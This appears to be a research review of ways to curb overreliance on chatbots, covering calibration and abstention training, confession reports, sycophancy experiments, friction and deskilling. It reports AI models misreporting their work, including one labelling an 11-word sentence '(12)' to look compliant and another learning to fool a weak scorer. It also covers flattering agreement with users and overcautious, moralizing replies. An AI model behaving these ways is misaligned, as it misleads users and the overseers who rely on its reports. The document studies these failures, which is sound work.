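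Calibration also improved on six other sets of questions, though by less. The average error on these sets was 21 points, compared with 46 after ordinary training and 40 before any reinforcement learning. So ordinary training made calibration slightly worse on unfamiliar questions, which gives some direct support to the argument by Kalai and colleagues.

Stated confidence became only moderately better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with its score on the training task rising from 0.50 (chance) to 0.69. The probabilities that the ordinarily trained model assigned to the words of its answers scored slightly higher, at 0.72, but were badly calibrated. So on familiar questions, the new reward mainly taught the model to state information it already had as a number. On unfamiliar questions, stated confidence scored higher than those probabilities (0.68 against 0.60).

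The loss of accuracy was small in most of these tests, but not all. In a version for mathematics, Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 written examples of how to discuss its uncertainty. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly, perhaps because the model lost some of what it had learned earlier. The method also needs questions whose answers software can check, and many questions that people ask chatbots aren't of that kind.

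Wu and colleagues found that the skill carries over to other subjects, but with limits. After training only on mathematics, their model separated right from wrong answers to obscure factual questions better than before (0.70, up from 0.56). However, it answered only 5.8% of these questions correctly. Even if software had hidden every answer with a stated confidence below 50%, users would still have seen a wrong answer to at least 40% of the questions. Wu and colleagues describe the model's calibration on these questions as comparable to that of much larger models. Its average error was about 45 points, which matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's but was clearly worse than Grok 4's 31.

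Researchers are still refining the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning. A deployer who can't retrain a model can correct its wording afterwards. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate how confident an answer sounds, adjust that estimate using past accuracy, and have a language model rewrite the answer with a suitable phrase such as "probably". This improved calibration by up to 58%, but language models, not people, estimated how confident each phrase would sound.

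### Training a model to report its own mistakes

A model can also give a faulty answer when it has enough information to tell that the answer is faulty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a request for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't count properly and wrote "(12)" after a first sentence of 11 words, which made the letter look correct. When the researchers then asked for a "confession", a separate report on the answer, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement.

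The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A second model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that broke a rule loses no reward by admitting it and earns a reward for reporting it honestly. OpenAI's researchers don't need to know in advance whether the answer broke a rule. They assume instead that an honest account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a false one that convinces the scorer.

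OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. That share would be about a fifth if the model broke them in 20% of its answers, and about a tenth if it broke them in 50%.

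In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to fool the scorer with its answers, which got worse while seeming to get better. Its confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported almost every violation. Apparently, telling the truth was an easier way to earn the reward for confessing than fooling the scorer again.

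Confessions are promising for catching shortcuts, but less so for factual errors. OpenAI found that when the model failed to confess, it was usually because it had misunderstood the instructions or had not noticed its mistake. If the model has no reason to doubt a false claim, its confession probably won't warn the user. In the bromide case, a model that didn't realise the question was about food would have had nothing to confess.

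OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and did the training on a relatively small scale. Confessions don't prevent bad answers, and producing one after every answer would take extra computing. Users would see a confession only if the product were built to request and display it. OpenAI proposes confessions mainly as a way for developers to monitor their models, which could still protect users indirectly if developers fix the faults they find.

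### How often current models guess

The company Artificial Analysis tests how often models answer wrongly when they should have abstained. Its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, consists of difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Every wrong answer counts as a guess, even if the model was confident but mistaken.

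The table gives results from October and November 2026. Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Guessed, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

A rate of 59% means that the model guesses wrongly on 59% of the questions it does not answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers are wrong. If it answers 60% of questions correctly, it gives wrong answers to 0.40 × 0.59 = 23.6% of all questions. If it answers 90% correctly, the same rate produces wrong answers to only 5.9%. A model that answers 40% correctly and guesses on just 11% of the rest gives wrong answers to 6.6%, slightly more than the model with 90% accuracy. A deployer therefore needs to know both the model's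 accuracy and this rate. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of all models, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), so its high rate applies to fewer questions than it would for a less knowledgeable model.

Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the best overall score, but it also guesses often. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score is essentially the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrong, which is roughly 57% of those it didn't get right. This score takes one point off for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of only 50% in the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. A higher threshold would make sense for advice about medication, where a model that guesses less could be the better choice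 even if it answers fewer questions correctly.

Models can guess less without losing accuracy. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a guessing rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. If accuracy went from 50% to 54%, for example, the share of questions answered wrongly would have fallen from 46% to about 23%. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from honesty training. The benchmark's questions changed in October, so the 51% can't be compared with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the newer model may not guess more than the older one. Models have clearly improved over a longer period, though. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

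The incentives have also begun to change. Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes a widely followed ranking, the Intelligence Index, and the October version gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on these questions and 5% to avoiding wrong answers. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, one more guess would raise its expected score only if that guess had at least an 83% chance of being right. This scoring is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but it makes up only 15% of the index.

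### From better answers to better decisions

These experiments scored the models' answers and did not observe users, so they don't show whether people accept fewer errors from models trained this way. Some training methods do take the listener into account, including LACIE, which *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) cites. But better calibration alone is little evidence of what users will do, since people often respond weakly to stated confidence.

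If abstaining reduces a model's wrong answers from 32 to 10 per 100 questions, users can accept at most 10 wrong answers, however careless they are. How users respond when the model declines is unknown. They may look up the answer, but they may also rephrase the question until the model answers, or switch to a chatbot that guesses.

Abstention could also make people less careful with the answers they do get. Suppose a model gives 32 wrong answers per 100 questions and users accept 70% of them, or about 22. If the model learns to abstain and gives only 10 wrong answers, users may trust it more and accept 90% of those, or 9. They would be worse at spotting mistakes but would accept fewer than half as many. A test that presents equal numbers of right and wrong answers would make the safer model look worse, because it would measure the higher acceptance rate but not the drop in wrong answers.

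## Does training models to flatter less reduce misplaced trust?

A sycophantic model may side with a user who is wrong even when it can produce the right answer, so training it to abstain or to state its confidence accurately doesn't fully solve the problem. Experiments show fairly consistently that people trust an AI more when it sides with them, but not yet that a less flattering model leads to more appropriate reliance.

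### How training on approval produces flattery

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters judge a model's answers partly by their own beliefs, so an answer that repeats a rater's mistake looks more accurate to that rater than one that corrects it. Raters may also simply enjoy agreement. In both cases, training rewards the model for agreeing. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes research that traces sycophancy to this kind of training. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites evidence that raters can favour answers that agree with the user even when these are no more truthful.

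A model can flatter people without telling them anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats sycophancy as biased selection of evidence. The model offers examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true, instead of examples typical of the real world. A user who assumes these examples are a fair sample will become more certain of the hypothesis, even if they reason perfectly.

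In an invented example, a woman suspects that a friend is avoiding her and asks a chatbot to look through the friend's last ten messages. Four are curt and six are warm. She starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the friend is avoiding her, and she would expect 80% of the messages to be curt if so and 40% if not.

- If the chatbot quotes two curt messages and three warm ones, the odds that the friend is avoiding her become (0.8² × 0.2³) ÷ (0.4² × 0.6³) = 0.15, a probability of 13%.
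- If it quotes all four curt messages and one warm one, the odds become (0.8⁴ × 0.2) ÷ (0.4⁴ × 0.6) = 5.3, a probability of 84%.

Every quotation is accurate in both cases, so links to the messages would not reveal the problem.

Personal advice may contain no factual claim to check. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use "social sycophancy" to mean excessive approval of a user's actions, views or self-image. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case from their data in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins "unfortunate".

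### How flattery affects people's view of their own conduct

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 4 Scout. In 2,000 disputes where readers of a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. On general advice questions, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher, which apparently means percentage points. This comparison excludes answers without a clear verdict, which made up more than two thirds of a typical model's answers. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier.

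The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, people talked with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, hidden instructions told the model to treat the user's actions either as reasonable or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

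The table shows how ratings on a seven-point scale differed between people who got the flattering AI and people who got the critical one.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
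| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

In the first and third experiments, people also trusted the flattering AI 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Changing the tone did not significantly affect how they judged the dispute. People trusted the advice more when they believed a human had written it rather than an AI, but flattery influenced both groups similarly.

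These are large effects for a single reply or conversation, but they don't measure flattery alone, because the comparison AI condemned the user, which may account for part of the difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, explaining that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody knows who was at fault, so some people may have been justified in feeling they were right.

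### Three weeks of flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 Americans. The studies used GPT-4o with different instructions, including a neutral version that offered several perspectives without taking a side.

The first three studies concerned emotional support. People said they wanted understanding and recognition more from those close to them than from an AI (228 participants). But the flattering AI provided more of both than the neutral one, though no more practical information (391 participants). After talking to the flattering AI, people expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and they felt less need to discuss the matter further (592 participants).

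In the fourth study, 1,364 people were assigned to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, chosen because approval might do harm. People usually preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering AI than with the neutral one (d = 0.19, a small effect). People with the flattering AI were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people.

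The shift towards asking the AI appeared early and lasted through the three weeks. It suggests that people were becoming more dependent on the AI, but the evidence that flattery distorted their judgment is weaker here than in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Compared with the neutral AI, the flattering one did not make people significantly more certain of their views or less humble about them. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering AI did not make them more likely to blame the other person in a conflict. These measures differ from those Cheng and colleagues used, but the results suggest that the critical AI contributed to the larger effects in their experiments.

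People reported stronger intentions to act on the flattering AI's advice than on the neutral AI's, which is the study's closest measure of reliance. The flattering AI's advice was also more self-focused. But intending to follow advice is overreliance only if the advice is bad, and the study did not separate good advice from bad.

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three unlabeled AIs and chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the flattering AI, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

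### What developers have changed

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT "overly flattering or agreeable". It had released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", Roth reported in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, OpenAI explained that training for users' immediate approval can reward flattery and that the standard tests had missed the problem. OpenAI's remedies included revised training objectives and better tests. When it released GPT-5 that August, OpenAI reported significant progress in reducing sycophancy.

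Developers now test for sycophancy before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes about 4,100 simulated investigations. One AI plays the users and sets up situations, and another, Anthropic's own Mythos 5, scores the model's behaviour, including unprompted "excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". The new model was less sycophantic overall than earlier ones. The scores depend on the chosen situations, so they are useful for comparing models but don't show how often flattery occurs in everyday use. Mythos 5 may also miss forms of flattery that both models produce.

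Anthropic has also measured sycophancy in real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them (quoted in Willison, 2026). The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality, where unwarranted agreement is harder for a model or a classifier to recognise because few claims have an agreed answer.

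Naveed and Fain used GPT-5.4-mini, a small model that predates GPT-6, for an independent test. They ran it without special instructions, with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and with milder or stronger instructions to flatter.

| Instructions | Accepted the user's framing | Right after a simulated user argued for a wrong answer | Right on neutral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 20% | 82% | 53% |
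| None | 50% | 60% | 54% |
| Flatter mildly | 59% | 45% | 54% |
| Flatter strongly | 72% | 9% | 54% |

All four versions of the model did about equally well on neutral questions, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. Without special instructions, the model also agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time, on two-option questions where a neutral model would average 50%. Instructions alone reduced this considerably, so a deployer can reduce flattery without retraining the model. But the simulated user in the second test always argued against the right answer, so a model that never changed its answer would do well, even though it would also reject valid corrections.

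### Does less flattery lead to better-placed trust?

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people talk with one of the four versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. People trusted the accuracy-first version less than the one without instructions (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5) and were less satisfied with it (3.76 against 4.41). The two flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the one without instructions on either measure. Ordinary models may already flatter people enough to gain whatever trust flattery can bring.

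Reducing flattery can reduce trust, but the policy questions have no agreed right answers, so it is unclear whether the lost trust was misplaced. People changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions. Confidence didn't simply rise with flattery: people lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, 9.7% with the most flattering version and 3.6% with the version without instructions. In a separate experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from the AI, and the four versions led to final drafts of similar quality.

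Lower trust may not make people less open to influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering AI about a real conflict. Some saw a banner warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced trust (d = 0.11 to 0.18) but had no significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or wanted to repair the relationship.

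The title of that paper is more definite than its results. The researchers planned to conclude that a label made no meaningful difference only if they could rule out an improvement of d = 0.15 or more. For the two labels that warned of flattery, only one of the four results met this standard, so the warnings may have had a small benefit that the experiment could not detect. The warnings also left the flattering advice unchanged, whereas training would change it.

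The best evidence about errors comes from an experiment by Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2026), which Naveed and Fain cite. In the experiment, sycophantic help could keep novices from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. Less flattery would therefore plausibly reduce overreliance, but a company would still have to test whether its own less sycophantic model has that effect.

The two-stage test is poorly suited to measuring whether less flattery reduces misplaced trust, because it discards every case in which the user's first answer matches the AI's advice. Flattery does its harm in those cases, by confirming a wrong answer that the user might otherwise have reconsidered. A better test would count how often people abandon a wrong first answer after using the original model, the model trained to flatter less, or no AI. It would also have to count how often they abandon a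 right one, since a model that disputes everything would make people give up right and wrong answers alike.

### When a model disagrees too much

Suppose that 100 people bring a chatbot their views, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong.

| Model | Right views it supports, of 70 | Wrong views it supports, of 30 | Share of supported views that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering: supports 90% of all views | 63 | 27 | 70% |
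| Contrary: supports 40% of all views | 28 | 12 | 70% |
| Discerning: supports 90% of right views and 20% of wrong ones | 63 | 6 | 91% |

The contrary model agrees with fewer mistaken views than the flattering one, but its agreement is just as uninformative, and it disputes 42 correct views. A developer who rewarded all disagreement could end up with this model. To produce the discerning model, training has to reward agreement when the user is right and disagreement when the user is wrong. That is difficult for personal advice, where the developer often has no right answer to compare with.

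Anthropic's tests show some sign of overcorrection. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than Mythos 5, but also less warm and more often a "wet blanket" (excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing). In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had fallen markedly in Claude Sonnet 5, while wet-blanket replies had become slightly more common. Overcorrection isn't inevitable, though, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that is less likely than its predecessors to add excessive or judgmental caveats.

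A colder model might drive people to a more flattering competitor, and they would also lose the colder model's good advice. That worry is reasonable because participants in these experiments preferred flattery, but the experiments measured ratings, intentions and a single choice, not whether customers leave. Users also don't always respond well to flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* cites experiments in which sycophancy combined with a very friendly manner reduced trust because people found it insincere. In the study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 45% of the people who tried all three styles chose the neutral or challenging AI.

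Developers could try to keep the warmth and remove only the unwarranted agreement. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both, so they can't tell which one people missed in the accuracy-first version. The two may be hard to separate in training, since Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found in a 2026 *Nature* paper that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model could instead ask questions that help people think through their situation before it takes a side. They did not test this, and people who want approval may find the questions as unwelcome as criticism.

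## Which problems does each approach leave unsolved?

The number of errors that users accept depends on how often the model is wrong and how often users accept its wrong answers:

accepted errors = number of answers × error rate × share of wrong answers accepted

Training a model to be more accurate or to abstain lowers its error rate. An interface change lowers the share of errors that users accept, but not the error rate itself. The table uses invented numbers to compare the two approaches for a chatbot that gives 1,000 answers.

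| | Wrong answers | Share accepted | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original product | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| New interface | 100 | 45% | 45 |
| New training | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| New training, but users grow less watchful | 50 | 80% | 40 |

In the last row, users lose part of the benefit because they trust the better model more. A smaller improvement could leave them accepting more errors than before. If training reduced wrong answers from 100 to 80 and acceptance rose to 80%, users would accept 64 errors, four more than with the original product.

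Each approach also tends to miss certain errors.

| Approach | Errors that still get through |
|---|---|
| Friction | Errors that users can't recognise even when they stop to think |
| Links to sources | Errors in answers whose links nobody opens, or whose sources contain the same error |
| Confidence signals | Errors about which the model is confident |
| Training to abstain | Errors about which the model is confident |
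| Training to flatter less | Errors unrelated to the user's own opinion |

Confidence signals and abstention both depend on the model's own estimate of whether it is right, so neither warns the user when the model is confident but wrong. Combining them may therefore reduce overreliance less than their separate results suggest. A link to an independent source could still expose such an error if the user opened it.

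### When friction stops paying

The formula omits the correct advice that users reject, and friction often makes them reject more of it. Suppose that friction reduces acceptance of wrong advice by 15 percentage points and acceptance of right advice by 3. These numbers are invented too. Consider only disagreements in which either the AI or the user is right, and let *q* be the share in which the AI is wrong. The change in correct decisions per disagreement is then

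0.15*q* − 0.03(1 − *q*).

Friction prevents more errors than it causes when *q*, the share of disagreements in which the AI is wrong, is greater than 0.03/(0.15 + 0.03), or one in six. If the AI is wrong in 30 of 100 disagreements, friction prevents 4.5 errors and causes 2.1. If the AI is wrong in only 10, friction prevents 1.5 errors and causes 2.7.

When an AI and a user disagree, the AI is usually wrong more often than it is overall, and how often depends on how much the user knows. This is the case, for example, on questions with two possible answers if the user's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated.

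| User is right alone | AI is right | AI is wrong, of disagreements | Does this friction help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 21% | Yes |
| 70% | 95% | 11% | No |
| 90% | 95% | 32% | Yes |

Improving the AI's accuracy from 90% to 95% is enough to make the friction harmful for the less knowledgeable user, who is usually wrong when disagreeing with a good model. The same friction still helps the expert, whose disagreements with the AI are more often due to the AI's mistakes.

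The threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, friction is worthwhile whenever the AI is wrong in more than about 4% of disagreements. Counting the user's lost time raises the threshold.

As models become more accurate, deployers therefore have more reason to limit friction to risky cases. Suppose the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 disagreements. Friction in every case would prevent 15 errors and cause 27. If the product could pick out 200 cases that included 60 of the wrong answers, friction in those cases alone would prevent 9 errors and cause about 4. The other 40 wrong answers would reach users without friction, which might reassure them, as the absence of a hedge can.

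A deployer can identify some risky cases by subject, such as questions about medication doses. To identify answers that are likely to be wrong, the product needs a model whose confidence is reliably higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Adding friction only in risky cases therefore depends partly on training.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

These calculations assume that the user has an answer to compare with the AI's. People without one can say they don't know, but they rarely do when an AI offers an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could get advice from a language model,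 Step 3.5 Flash. Its advice was almost always wrong, because the researchers had chosen details that online texts seldom mention.

In one experiment, people answered "I don't know" 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it. Across all the groups with no money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it, so the AI's answers must have replaced some correct answers as well as "I don't know" responses. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake also felt surer of themselves with AI, averaging 75.9 out of 100 compared with 29.6 without it.

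Three of the experiments also tested whether money made people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". The table shows the results for 843 people who got a reminder of these rules with every question. The share of wrong answers is the remainder after subtracting the shares of right answers and "I don't know" responses.

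| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With money at stake, people asked for the AI's advice less often and got more answers right, but they still did much worse than people without AI. Based on these averages, a person would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and 3 cents without it. Money had a similar effect on how often people answered "I don't know" with and without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had expected it to increase those answers less when AI was available.

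Hiding advice behind a button seems to do little to protect people who have no answer of their own. When no money was at stake, people who had to ask for the advice did so on 5.3 of the six questions on average. In a further experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, "I don't know" responses (1% without money at stake and 7% with it) were about as rare as when people had to ask, although this comparison is between separate experiments.

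Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain their results, because the tool was unreliable. But participants had no easy way to know that, and someone who expects a chatbot to be right most of the time has good reason to prefer its answer to none. The experiments show how much harm deference does when the AI is wrong, but the researchers say it remains untested whether people defer too much to an AI that is usually right.

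Newer models would have made fewer of these errors. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often right about the other films, but all three answered the hardest question incorrectly, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. A user who had just received several correct answers would have had even less reason to doubt the wrong one. A model trained to abstain might have declined to answer, but the experiments did not include one.

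### What makes people more selective

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from using an AI like a calculator, to help with part of one's own reasoning. In their three experiments, 1,372 people worked on seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

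In the first experiment, people consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles, following 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have reached the tempting wrong answer alone. Comparing solve rates is more informative. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it.

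By these figures, access to the AI would raise people's average accuracy if the AI were right more than about 36% of the time. Following a good model without much thought can therefore produce better answers than working alone, at least on puzzles that most people get wrong. Shaw agrees that surrender isn't always bad. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), he says the important thing is to know whether AI is helping you think or thinking for you.

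Time pressure did not make people follow wrong advice more often. In the second experiment, people with 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 74.6% for people without a limit. People with the time limit solved fewer puzzles, with or without AI.

The third experiment, with 450 people, did make participants more selective. Half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right.

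| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Solved the puzzle when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People followed wrong advice less often and right advice more often. A remedy with both effects improves decisions however accurate the AI is, but most friction designs have not achieved both.

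But the bonus and feedback did not reduce the harm from wrong advice. Compared with having no AI, wrong advice lowered the share of puzzles people solved by 11.7 percentage points without the bonus and feedback, and by 18.7 points with them. The figures without AI are less precise because they come from only one puzzle per person. Still, the bonus and feedback seem to have made people better at the puzzles in general, while wrong advice continued to lower their performance.

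Shaw and Nave always gave the bonus and the feedback together, so their experiment can't show which one mattered. Money without feedback had a modest effect in the film experiments, which suggests the feedback was important, but the tasks and payments differed. A programming tool can sometimes give such feedback by running the code, but a chatbot usually can't do so for health advice.

Shaw advises people who want to preserve their skills to form their own answer before consulting an AI, then use the AI to challenge or refine it. The three experiments did not test this advice. He and Nave plan to look for interface changes that reduce uncritical reliance without losing the benefits of AI.

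### When correct answers do harm

Even if a model never made mistakes, users could still become dependent on it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested the effect of correct help in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants worked alone, while others solved problems with GPT-5, which had the correct solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After about 10 minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

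| Task | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All these differences were significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment exaggerates the harm because it excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the AI helped weak participants reach three. Exclusions, including those for inattention, removed 3% of the AI group and 25% of the group without AI. The second experiment instead screened everyone with a short test before the AI was available, so its gap of 6 percentage points is a better estimate for fractions.

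People who worked alone also got more practice, so the gap may reflect learning that the AI users missed rather than the loss of a skill they already had. Liu and colleagues warn that such effects could build up over months or years, but they tested people only minutes after removing the AI. A longer school trial found a similar pattern. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), access to GPT-4 improved high-school students' performance in mathematics practice by 48%, but they scored 17% lower than other students in a later exam without it.

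The way people used the AI may matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated. The two groups of AI users had similar scores on an earlier test, but it contained only three easy problems.

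*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period. Over four weeks, 67 people attended three sessions in which they judged whether news headlines and pictures were real or fake. In each session they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone. Before the study, the researchers removed the six items that the AI had misjudged.

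The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items people discussed with it. People who started with the wrong judgment changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right one kept it in 99%. Under a two-stage test, this would count as very good reliance. But people's accuracy on the new items at the end of a session was 15.3 points lower in the last week than in the first, almost entirely because they got worse at recognising fake items.

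The 15-point drop is weaker evidence of lost skill than it sounds. Accuracy at the start of a session, before people used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. By the end of a session, people may have been tired, or may have stopped looking closely because the chatbot had just been doing it for them. The study also had no group that did the task without AI, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. Conner-Simons's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the drop as a decline from before the study, but the original paper compares accuracy at the ends of sessions.

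Rani and colleagues also looked for conversation styles that correlated with better judgment later. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to recognise fake items better on their own afterwards (r = 0.29), though not while using it (r = −0.18, not significant). Questions about how confident people were correlated with worse performance afterwards (r = −0.42). The researchers compared many styles and did not assign them at random, so these results are ideas to test in new experiments. They give some reason to think that asking about the evidence is more useful than asking about confidence.

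### Could developers train models to hold back?

To reduce dependence, a model would sometimes have to withhold an answer it could give and offer a hint instead. Current models seldom do this unprompted, according to *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026). In the study, four models each played a teacher who watched a student solve a problem and could step in once. The student was a smaller language model, and the 1,500 problems covered mathematics, faulty code and brain teasers.

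The models stepped in on 90% of the problems, on average after seeing only 18% of the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. The help corrected the student's answer in 25.5% of cases and made a correct answer wrong in 5.4%, but it did not reliably help the student with similar problems afterwards.

Fifty people played the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers. They stepped in less often than the models (74% against 94%) and much later, after seeing 74% of the reasoning instead of 24%. They revealed the full solution in 5.4% of their messages, compared with 14.2% for the models. Most were not experienced teachers, and their behavior isn't necessarily best for learning. The simulated student also can't get bored, lose confidence or give up, so the results tell us more about how models help than about how that help affects people.

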